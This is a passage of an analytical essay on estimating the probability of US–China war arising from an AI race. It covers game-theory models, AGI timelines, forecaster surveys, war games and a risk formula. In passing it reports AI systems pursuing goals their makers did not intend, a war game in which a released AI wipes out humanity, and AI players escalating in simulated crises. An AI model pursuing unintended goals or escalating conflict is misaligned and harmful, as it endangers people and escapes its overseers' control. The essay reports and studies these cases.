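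The attacks that states are most likely to make are probably the least likely to lead to war. If covert sabotage has a 20% chance of happening and a 2% chance of escalating to war, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of war. A missile strike with a 1% chance of happening and a 40% chance of escalating adds the same amount. With these figures, an analyst who asks only about missile strikes will miss half the risk. There is little evidence about either rate of escalation, because the peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes all hit countries without nuclear weapons.

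The next table summarizes each author's view of each link in the chain. The entries are interpretations, because none of these authors gives a figure for any link. A dash means the author says little about that link.

| Author | Leaders expect an unacceptable advantage | They think force would stop it | They attack | War follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | High | High | High if a rival bids for dominance | – |
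| Delaney | High | Doubtful | Strong motive | – |
| Brundage | High | – | High | – |
| Kreps | High while progress is hard to see | – | Higher through miscalculation | Higher through miscalculation |
| Rendall and colleagues | Low now, higher if AI visibly takes off | Doubtful | Low, but possible | Possible, even with nuclear weapons |
| Mueller | Uncertain | Depends on the target | Low for open attacks, higher for covert ones | Possible even from small attacks |
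| Fearon | Low if they judge AI correctly | – | Low outside a crisis | – |
| Burdette and Demelash | Depends on their beliefs about AGI | Depends on how AI is built | Low | Fear of it discourages attacks |

The agreement among the lower estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who discuss the same question with one another tend to make the same mistakes. RAND published Burdette and Demelash's study and co-commissioned the essays by Fearon and Mueller. Burdette and Mueller also co-wrote an article arguing that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

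Two other routes to war bypass the chain. Brundage describes one, a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any leader can intervene. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, but that evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions. The other route is a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that both sides might then bomb each other's data centres, even if the war was not mainly about AI. Before comparing two estimates, a reader should check whether both include such a war.

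### Speed and ambiguity

Brundage and the political scientist Sarah Kreps disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Brundage thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as governments adopt AI for military use. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were similarly unsure of each other. She hopes AGI, once it exists, will help governments predict how rivals would interpret their actions.

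They could both be right about the risk in a given year. Suppose a slow race has a 0.5% chance of war each year for twenty years, and a fast one has a 2% chance each year for three years. The total chance of war is 9.5% for the slow race and 5.9% for the fast one. The fast race is riskier overall only if its yearly risk exceeds about 3.3%. This favours Kreps, but it assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. If the first state to get AGI would be tempted to protect its monopoly by attacking, as Burdette and Demelash's ranking implies, the danger could peak afterwards.

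Much of the disagreement is also about openness. Kreps wants a fast race in which rivals can see each other's progress through published test results and visible computing capacity. Brundage fears a fast race between rivals who distrust each other, and prefers a slower one with safety standards that each side can verify. Neither wants a secretive race at any speed. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. If competition makes states more secretive as well as faster, the open race she considers safer may be impossible.

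### Two models of the race

Game theorists have tried to work out how the United States and China would behave if each responded rationally to the other. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs the benefit of reaching AGI first against the perceived risk of developing it too quickly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

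In this invented example, a state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. Each state that races also creates a danger, such as losing control of an AI, that lowers both states' results by 4. Each cell lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
| United States races | 6, −14 | −8, −8 |

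If China holds back, the United States gets 6 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −8 by racing and −14 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and both lose 8. This is the game's *equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. If the danger lowered the payoff from racing by 11 instead of 4, holding back would be better whatever the other side did. The better choice changes when the perceived danger from racing equals the benefit of being first, so a government that changed its mind about AI safety could switch between racing and holding back.

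In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds a series of games between the same two countries. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses whether to cooperate or sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which might come from an AGI breakthrough), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable.

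The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose each country gets 5 per round if both cooperate, 2 if both sabotage, and 6 if it alone sabotages. Both value the next round at 0.9 times the present one. Cooperating forever is then worth 50 to each country. A country that sabotages gets 6 in the first round and, if the other retaliates forever, 2 in every later round. This is worth 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, so cooperation can last.

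A wonder weapon could change this by ending the game before the other side can retaliate. If a country that sabotages has a chance *q* of gaining dominance worth 200 from the next round on, sabotage is worth 24 + 162*q*, which is more than 50 when *q* is above about 16%. These payoffs are invented, and Root may reach the result differently, but they show why the promise of future cooperation does little to restrain a state that thinks it might win outright.

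Pre-emptive strikes add a different problem, because whether war occurs can depend on what each side expects the other to do, and the payoffs don't determine those expectations. Suppose that both sides get 0 if neither strikes and −12 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets −5 and its victim gets −20. Each side would rather wait if it expects the other to wait, and strike if it expects the other to strike, so peace and war are both equilibria. Each side should strike if it thinks the other has more than about a 38% chance of striking.

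Root ends by adding dangers that the two countries share and accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation, much as a larger cost of racing does in the example above.

The equilibria in these models describe what rational governments would do if the payoffs were correct. They don't give a probability of war, and in the first example war is not one of the possible outcomes. To get a probability, an analyst would have to estimate how likely different payoffs are, which equilibrium the states would reach if there is more than one, and how often real governments depart from the theory. Such departures may be common, since players in the Nanjing experiment often kept the peace when the equilibrium was war and also often fought when the equilibrium was peace. The models are more useful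 for showing which beliefs would change a state's choice.

### How soon AGI arrives

These judgements depend on when their authors expected AGI. Writing in 2025, Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Fearon said his argument did not depend much on the date, though an earlier arrival might cause more panic.

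Forecasts made since then still differ widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens by 2100. Rendall and colleagues cite an older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, which gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

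An earlier arrival of AGI would affect the first link most. Leaders who see AI doing its own research will find it harder to dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction, and they can become alarmed long before armed forces have absorbed the technology. So the delay Mueller describes between invention and use is less reassuring about preventive attacks than about the balance of power. But if progress is fast enough, a rival may get AGI before other governments understand what is happening, leaving them no chance to prevent it.

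The second link could also become stronger, since a state would have less time to disperse its data centres, hide its missiles or build other countermeasures of the kind Fearon relies on. The third would probably strengthen too, because diplomats would have less time to agree on rules or set up ways of managing a crisis. The fourth should change least, because a nuclear power can retaliate for an attack in 2027 about as well as for one in 2040, unless AI has undermined its arsenal by then.

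Timelines also affect an absolute estimate, even when none of the links changes. Suppose that the years around AGI's arrival carry a 5% chance of war, regardless of when it arrives. If there is an 80% chance that those years fall within the next decade, they add 4 percentage points to the decade's risk. If the chance is 15%, they add 0.75 points. Two analysts who agree about how states would behave could therefore give ten-year estimates of this risk that differ by a factor of about five.

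This adjustment is wrong for an estimate that already assumes AGI is coming. Burdette and Demelash ask what would happen if rapid progress continued, so a reader who reduces their "low" estimate further because AGI may be decades away has probably counted the same doubt twice.

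## Expert forecasts, war games and simulations

Few people who argue about AI and war give a probability, so anyone who wants one has to ask. Forecasting organisations do this by putting precise questions to large groups and combining the answers. Other researchers run exercises in which people play governments in an imagined crisis. These exercises can show how a war might start, but the share that end in war is not the probability of war, though it is easily mistaken for it.

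### How forecasters put a number on war

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many questions with fixed deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know the outcomes. The British government runs one, called Cosmic Bazaar, for its own staff. According to *Forecasting Newsletter April 2021*, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts there in about a year, using only public information.

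Most tournaments use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the chance is 10%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.09, while saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 0% gives 0.10. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but for unlikely events, rounding down to zero makes the score only slightly worse.

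Public platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect forecasts from anyone who signs up and combine them into one figure. Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 2 cents implies a probability of roughly 2%. Expert surveys are easier to run, but respondents usually answer only once, sometimes in words instead of numbers, and have little to lose by being wrong.

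### Recent figures

Most recent forecasts that bear on war between the United States and China are about Taiwan. In November 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sent its annual survey to about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts, and about 620 replied. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports that respondents gave an even chance to a severe crisis over Taiwan in 2026 that would involve the United States. If one such crisis in fifty led to an American–Chinese war, an even chance of a crisis would mean a 1% chance of war by this route.

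The Council's scale has three levels. An event with an even chance is "moderate", and anything from "improbable to highly unlikely" is "low", so a war with a 20% chance and a war with a 1% chance would get the same rating. Respondents rated 28 of the 30 events as moderate or high. If all 28 had at least an even chance, about 14 or more of them should happen in 2026. American strikes in Venezuela (rated high) and renewed fighting between Iran and Israel (rated moderate) both happened by the end of February, but these two events are little evidence that the ratings are accurate without a count of how many of the other 26 happened.

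Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026, according to Improve the News' *Metaculus*, a page of claims from the platform. On 28 April 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 2% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 30 June, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* China did not invade by that date.

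The 2% covers only nine weeks. At a steady rate it would come to about 11% over a year, which is odd because an invasion should be less likely than an attack or blockade of any kind. The price may be high partly because anyone betting against an invasion had to tie up 98 cents for two months to win 2 cents. If that money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, even a trader certain there would be no invasion would have wanted about 0.7 cents to make up for the lost interest. About a third of the price may therefore reflect lost interest rather than the risk of invasion.

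Some specialists thought the risk was even lower. In March 2026 the analyst Amanda Hsiao argued that China's purge of its top military leaders had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

Small differences in a question's wording can change which event is being forecast. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) asked about a deadly clash between Taiwan and China before 1 October 2026. Two deaths in total were enough, whereas the usual threshold for a war is 1,000. Law enforcement personnel counted as well as soldiers, so a fight between coastguard crews could have qualified.

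In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, about half of them American. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected another world war within ten years. According to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026), 70% predicted a conflict over Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier.

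If 40% of experts in a survey expect a world war, the average probability across all respondents could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%, assuming each predicted a war only if they thought it more likely than not. The average would be about 20% if the 40% thought war barely more likely than not and everyone else ruled it out. It would be about 70% if the 40% were certain and everyone else thought war just short of an even chance. Even 20% over ten years is 2.2% a year, which is well within the range of baselines for great-power war.

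In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more than a hundred nuclear experts and about forty *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5%, and the median superforecaster said 1%. Spread over 21 years, that is about 0.24% and 0.05% a year, far below Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war. Some nuclear wars would kill fewer than ten million people, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

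| Event | When asked | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe Taiwan crisis involving the United States in 2026 | November 2025 | About 620 officials and experts | Even chance |
| Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan during 2026 | Not stated | Metaculus forecasters | 10% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 30 June 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Polymarket traders | 2% |
| Conflict over Taiwan within ten years | November–December 2025 | 447 strategists and foresight specialists | 70% of them predict it |
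| World war within ten years | November–December 2025 | The same 447 people | 40% of them predict it |
| More than ten million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | Published 2024 | Nuclear experts | About 5% |
| More than ten million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | Published 2024 | Superforecasters | 1% |

None of these is a probability of war between the United States and China, and none isolates the effect of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations leaves technological change out of its survey because the effects are too hard to judge over a single year.

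The choice of experts also affects which dangers a survey covers. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, asked dozens of senior experts about the external risks facing China in 2026. Its summary highlights unpredictable American politics and Japan's move to the right. An American survey about Chinese aggression could easily miss a war that began with a dispute between China and Japan, though some of the Council's respondents suggested such a war as an additional concern.

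### Asking about war with and without AGI

Forecasters can also estimate the relative probability of war directly. An organiser asks them how likely a war is by 2035 if AGI arrives by 2030, and how likely it is if AGI does not arrive by then. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a risk ratio. The organiser can also check that each forecaster's answers are consistent, because their overall probability of war by 2035 must lie between the two.

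As with past power shifts, though, hostility can distort the ratio, because it could both speed up AI and lead to war. Suppose there is an even chance that relations between the United States and China will be hostile over the next few years. If they are, both governments invest heavily in AI, which gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and the chance of war by 2035 is 6%. If relations are calm, those chances are 20% and 1%. Suppose also that AGI itself has no effect on the risk of war.

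If AGI arrives by 2030, there is a 75% chance that relations are hostile, so the chance of war is 4.75%. If it does not, the chance of hostile relations is one third, and the chance of war is about 2.7%. A forecaster who understood this would correctly report that war is about 1.8 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030. But a government that delayed AGI because of that ratio, without improving relations, would not reduce the risk of war.

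War could also delay AGI. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan in 2028, the supply of advanced chips would collapse and AGI would probably not arrive by 2030. This possibility raises the forecast probability of war in a world without AGI, which makes AGI look safer than it is. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking only about wars that begin after 2030, assuming none has begun before then. To separate the effect of AGI from that of the rivalry, the organiser could ask for the probability of war with and without AGI, first under hostile relations and then under calm ones. The organiser could also ask how likely war would be if AGI came early for a reason unrelated to the rivalry, such as a chance discovery in a university.

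Nobody can fully score a pair of conditional forecasts, because only one of the two conditions will come true. If AGI arrives by 2030, the organiser has to cancel the question about a world without it. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on the scored questions and still be badly wrong about the ratio between the two probabilities.

### How well officials judge probabilities

Governments often rely on their own officials' judgement rather than forecasting tournaments. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials, about a quarter of them civilians, were studying at four military colleges, which officers usually attend shortly before or after becoming colonels. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40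 statements was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements concerned current facts, so Friedman could score the estimates immediately.

The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

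The officials also did worse than the public volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Events that the volunteers considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, while statements that the officials considered equally likely were true 62% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions.

Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others about the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% rather than 100%. Asking officials only for the chance of war might therefore produce a higher figure than asking them to divide 100% between war and peace.

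Brief training improved officials' accuracy. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it, and almost all of the improvement came from giving less certain answers. The trained group still scored worse than 0.250, the score for answering 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show how long the improvement lasts.

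These were quick answers to a classroom survey, and a considered intelligence assessment may be better. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But he argues that first impressions influence later judgements. The officials' overconfidence was also even greater on the few questions about the future.

His practical advice needs adjusting before it is applied to the probability of war. He suggests that officials who think something unlikely should put its chance closer to 40% than to 10%. That makes sense for a survey with plenty of true statements, where someone who knows little should stay near 50%. But if great-power wars begin in about 1% of years, the estimate to stay near is 1%. An official who guessed 10% after reading an alarming report and then became less confident should probably lower the estimate, not raise it.

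### Why forecasts of rare wars are hard to check

Calibration is easiest to test when events are common. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 50% chance and 80 of them happen, the forecaster is poorly calibrated. When the event is a rare kind of war, a decade of peace provides very little evidence about calibration, and even two centuries may not provide enough.

Suppose the true chance of some kind of war is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% every year and another says 3%. In each peaceful year, the first gains 0.0008 on the second in total Brier score. In a year when war begins, the second gains 0.0392 on the first, which is 49 times as much. After 200 years, the second forecaster would still have a 14% chance of being level or ahead. Using many pairs of states instead of many years would help less than the number of pairs suggests, because pairs do not go to war independently.

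Long-range forecasts also take a long time to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used expert judgements from 1988 and 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, but completed the analysis only in 2022 and 2023.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask about smaller steps that could lead to war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* asked professional forecasters from Metaculus about escalation between the United States and China, with most questions covering the following five years. One question asked whether either country would build a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028. Even that answer depends on what is public by 2038, presumably because governments would keep such a change secret.

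A good record of forecasting common events can only partly substitute for a record on rare ones. In a study of 888,328 forecasts, Friedman and his colleagues found that rounding good forecasters' probabilities made the forecasts less accurate. But a forecaster who can distinguish 60% from 70% may still be unable to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

### What war games produce

In April 2026 RAND introduced Breakwater, a game about the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash had analysed. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes how competitors in the game's AI race may attack each other's AI industry with military force, cyber operations or other means. The game's designers want to learn when players would resort to such attacks, how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

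The early games produced observations and hypotheses, not probabilities. Unlike the formal race models, a game does not require its designer to work out every option in advance. Players can misread each other, change their minds or think of an attack the designer overlooked. An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, dealt more broadly with how AGI might affect relations between states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons about how national leaders might make decisions as AGI arrives.

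The designers' beliefs more visibly affect what happens in Intelligence Rising, another game about a race to AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with twelve players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful AI without being sure it was safe, and the AI wiped out humanity.

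The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, rather than the players, supplied the link between export controls and war, so the game is not evidence that such controls make war more likely. The rules also assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The game's creators admit that it is a flawed way to predict the future. Gruetzemacher hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

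Games can also serve as rehearsals. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US Congress practised responding to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Such an exercise can be worthwhile even if its scenario is very unlikely.

### Why the share of games that end in war is not a probability

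The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank that hosted the lawmakers' exercise, also ran a series of games about nuclear weapons and Taiwan. The Republic of Agora (2024), a website that reposts think-tank reports, carries the results. Every game began from the same situation, but the series produced five different outcomes. In two games, the Chinese team opened with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which damages electronics over a wide area. One American team responded in kind and the other did not, but both games then continued with conventional fighting.

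The Chinese team's invasion came close to defeat in twelve games, and in seven of these the team recommended using nuclear weapons. The American responses included withdrawing and accepting a Chinese enclave on Taiwan, trying to destroy China's nuclear forces, and attacking what China valued most, such as its cities.

Seven out of twelve is 58%, but this is the chance of a nuclear recommendation once China has invaded Taiwan and is losing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China invades within ten years, and that China would come close to defeat in half of such invasions. Even if real Chinese leaders behaved exactly like the players, the chance of reaching this point and making the same recommendation would be only about 2.9%. The designers began with a war to study how one might turn nuclear. If they had begun with an ordinary year of tense diplomacy, most of the games might have ended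 without a war.

Twelve games are also too few to give a precise figure. Even if they were independent samples of how such teams behave, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. They are probably less informative than independent samples, since they all shared the same rules and opening.

Players do not suffer the consequences of their decisions either, and a player may escalate out of curiosity. In the Nanjing experiment, players fought much less when fighting cost more, even though the stakes were low. A game in which players lose nothing in a nuclear war may therefore make war look too likely. However, players also do not face some of the pressures that can push leaders towards war, such as the fear of losing office after a humiliating retreat. It is hard to know which bias is larger in any particular game.

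A war game can be well run without predicting anything. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, lists some necessary conditions for a valid game. The sponsor's aims must suit a game and shape its design, the players must follow that design, and the reporting must be honest and complete. None of these conditions requires the game to end in war as often as the real situation would. The group also warns that people can manipulate a game at any stage, from first contact with the sponsor onwards.

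### Finding paths and comparing conditions

A single game can reveal a path to war that nobody had considered. For example, if a player in Breakwater thought of attacking the power grid to cripple a rival's AI programme, analysts could add that attack to their list of risks. They would still need other evidence to estimate its probability.

Analysts can also use games to compare conditions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 officials began playing out how the United States and China might act and respond to each other as AGI approached, to see how the race might develop under different circumstances.

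*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises set after the arrival of AGI. Players who believed that AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive American response. This fits the theory that an expected power shift makes states more willing to fight. But the players brought these beliefs with them, and people who are hawkish by temperament may be more inclined both to expect a decisive advantage and to favour aggression.

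A designer can deal with this by randomly assigning the belief, for example by telling half of the teams that AGI will give the leader a lasting advantage and the other half that rivals will soon catch up. The comparison needs many games. If six out of ten games ended in war under one condition and three out of ten under the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. With 24 wars in 40 games against 12 in 40, that probability falls to about 1%. Eighty games with experienced officials would be very expensive, so designers may be tempted to use AI players instead.

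The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used human and AI players to study a war over Taiwan. It held an exercise, trained a language model on the results and used the model to generate further simulations. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concludes in its account of the method that using nuclear weapons within the region would not automatically lead to an all-out exchange. A second brief from the Heritage Foundation (2026) adds that such a conflict could be long and indecisive.

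The analysts had built their theory of escalation into the simulations meant to test it. If the theory is wrong, or if the people in the original exercise were unusually cautious, the same error could appear in every simulation. A thousand runs would then be little better evidence about real governments than the original exercise alone.

Using AI players without such training does not solve the problem. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. The cause could be the scenario, the instructions or the models' training text. Until researchers can tell these apart, a high rate of war among AI players may reflect the models more than the crisis.

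## Combining a baseline and a ratio into one estimate

An analyst who can't find a forecast of the exact war in question can estimate its probability by combining a baseline with a risk ratio. The baseline comes from the record of past wars. For example, Clauset's constant-rate model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 0.6% a year. The risk ratio comes from studies of past power shifts. The analyst also has to judge how likely states are to come to expect that one of them will gain a decisive advantage, and how many years that expectation would last.

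### The formula and a worked case

Annual rates are easier to combine than probabilities because they simply add up. Let *b* be the baseline rate, *R* the risk ratio, *n* the number of years in the forecast and *m* the number of those years in which states expect a decisive advantage. The expected number of wars is then

*H* = *b* × (*n* − *m*) + *b* × *R* × *m*

The chance of at least one war is 1 − e^(−*H*). If *q* is the probability that the dangerous period occurs at all, then

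Overall chance = (1 − *q*) × (chance without the period) + *q* × (chance with it)

This example uses invented inputs: a baseline of 0.3% a year for a war between two particular great powers, and a 40% chance that a ratio of 5 applies for five of the next ten years.

- Without the dangerous period, ten years at 0.3% add up to 3%, which converts to a 3.0% chance of war.
- With it, five years at 0.3% and five at 1.5% add up to 9%, which converts to 8.6%.
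- Overall, 60% of 3.0% plus 40% of 8.6% is 5.2%.

A ratio of 5 during the dangerous period raises the ten-year risk by much less than a factor of 5. The decade's risk is 2.9 times as high with the dangerous period as without it, and the overall estimate of 5.2% is only about 1.8 times the ten-year baseline of 3.0%. Multiplying that baseline by 5 would give 15%, which is too high because it assumes that the dangerous period is certain to occur and lasts all ten years.

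The 5.2% estimate also applies only until governments can tell whether the dangerous period has begun. They should then estimate the remaining risk for the situation they are in.

### How much each input matters

The next table varies the baseline and the ratio, and keeps the 40% chance of a five-year dangerous period.

| Baseline | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
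| 0.3% a year | 3.5% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| 1% a year | 11% | 16% | 23% |

The highest estimate is 19 times the lowest, although a reasonable person could defend any of these inputs. Most of the spread comes from the baseline. Raising it tenfold multiplies the estimate by about nine, while raising the ratio fivefold roughly doubles it.

An approximation shows why. When the risks are small, the overall chance is close to

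*b* × *n* × [1 + *q* × (*m*/*n*) × (*R* − 1)]

For the worked case, this gives 3% × (1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 4), or 5.4%. The baseline scales the whole estimate, but the ratio affects only the dangerous years, which may never come. For the same reason, raising the chance of a dangerous period from 40% to 80% increases the estimate only from 5.2% to 7.5%.

Debates about AI and war mostly concern the ratio and whether a dangerous period is coming. The baseline probably deserves more discussion when the goal is to estimate the total risk of war, but the ratio matters much more for estimating how much AI adds to that risk. In the middle case AI adds 2.3 percentage points, and if the ratio were 2 it would add only 0.6.

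### The average or the range

The plain average of 1.2%, 5.2% and 23% is about 10%, nearly twice the middle estimate. Because the inputs multiply, the high estimate is more than 17 points above the middle one, while the low estimate is only four points below it. The high case, which requires both a high baseline and a high ratio, accounts for more than three-quarters of the average, so it is the case most worth checking before using the average. Weighting all nine combinations in the table equally lowers the average to 8.0% but leaves the median at 5.2%.

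A plain average also gives the three cases equal weight. If the analyst considers the middle case 80% likely and each of the others 10% likely, the weighted average is 6.6%.

A decision should use the average when the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of war. Suppose a government values the loss from a war at $10 trillion, and a measure costing $70 billion would cut the ten-year risk by a tenth. The government would reject the measure at the middle estimate, where it is worth $52 billion, but should adopt it because it is worth $97 billion at the average. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a similar principle to power plants. According to a staff paper from the NRC (1999), the agency's safety goals refer to the mean of the probability distribution, though the staff also wanted decisions to take account of every type of uncertainty.

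The range of estimates matters, not just the average, when a government could learn more before deciding. If it could find out which of the three estimates was right, it would pay for the measure only in the high case, where the measure is worth $226 billion. Finding out first would be worth $52 billion on average, after subtracting the cost of the measure, compared with $27 billion for paying at once. The government could therefore spend up to $25 billion on finding out, if the delay did no harm.

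Research cannot remove all uncertainty, however. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes randomness, which nobody can reduce, from gaps in knowledge, which more intelligence might fill. It adds that new information can increase uncertainty, for example when analysts discover that a system can fail in a way they had not considered.

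### Common mistakes

Counting the technology twice is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose forecasters put the ten-year chance of war at 5.2%, already allowing for AI. An analyst who treats this as the baseline converts it to 0.54% a year, applies the ratio of 5 and gets 9.1%. The analyst would first have to divide the forecast by about 1.8 to remove AI's effect. Forecasters seldom explain how much of their figure comes from AI, so it may be best to calculate the estimate both with and without this adjustment.

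Ratios can overlap too. Suppose an AI race multiplies the yearly risk of war by 5, partly by making relations hostile, and hostile relations by themselves multiply it by 3. The 5 already includes the hostility that the race causes, so a baseline of 0.3% a year rises to 1.5%. Multiplying by 3 as well would count that hostility twice and give 4.5%. The National Academies list independence among the simplifying assumptions that may be inappropriate.

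Another mistake is to add the chance of an attack to the chance of a war. If a dangerous period brings a 2% chance of an attack each year, and a quarter of attacks lead to war, the annual chance of war rises from a baseline of 0.3% to 0.8%, not 2.3%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) has a similar problem in its estimate of the chance that a nuclear war would delay AI. Longer-term forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of a world war at roughly 20 to 45%, while superforecasters and experts in a separate tournament gave a 2% chance of a nuclear war that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The paper "split the difference" at a 10% chance of a great-power nuclear war, then multiplied by a 70% chance that the war would be severe enough to delay AI, to get 7%. But a world war need not be nuclear, and a nuclear war could delay AI without killing a tenth of humanity.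 The paper acknowledges the second point and treats the 2% as a lower bound, but splitting the difference between these two forecasts still doesn't give the chance of a great-power nuclear war.

A chain of conditions can leave out whole routes to war. The National Academies identify seven types of scenario that might lead to nuclear war: preventive, pre-emptive, escalatory, catalytic (in which a third party sets off the war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. They warn that leaving out any conceivable type leads to an underestimate of the risk. If the preventive route has a 1% chance and the other six have 0.5% each, an analyst who considers only the preventive route will report about a quarter of the total. Adding all seven can overestimate the risk, though, because the types overlap. For example, a war started by a faulty warning could count as both accidental and misinformed.

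The same omission can affect the ratio. If a power shift makes preventive wars five times as likely, and half of the baseline risk comes from preventive wars, the yearly risk rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. The ratio for all wars is then 3, unless the shift also makes other kinds of war more likely.

Listing more routes can also make the estimate too high. The National Academies cite an experiment in which people estimated the share of American deaths that have unnatural causes. Those who estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately gave a total about 70% higher than those who made a single estimate. Adding detail to a scenario also tends to make it seem more likely, even though each added condition can only make it less likely. Estimates therefore tend to be too low when the list is short and too high when it is long and vivid. Comparing the total with the historical baseline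 is a useful check on both errors.

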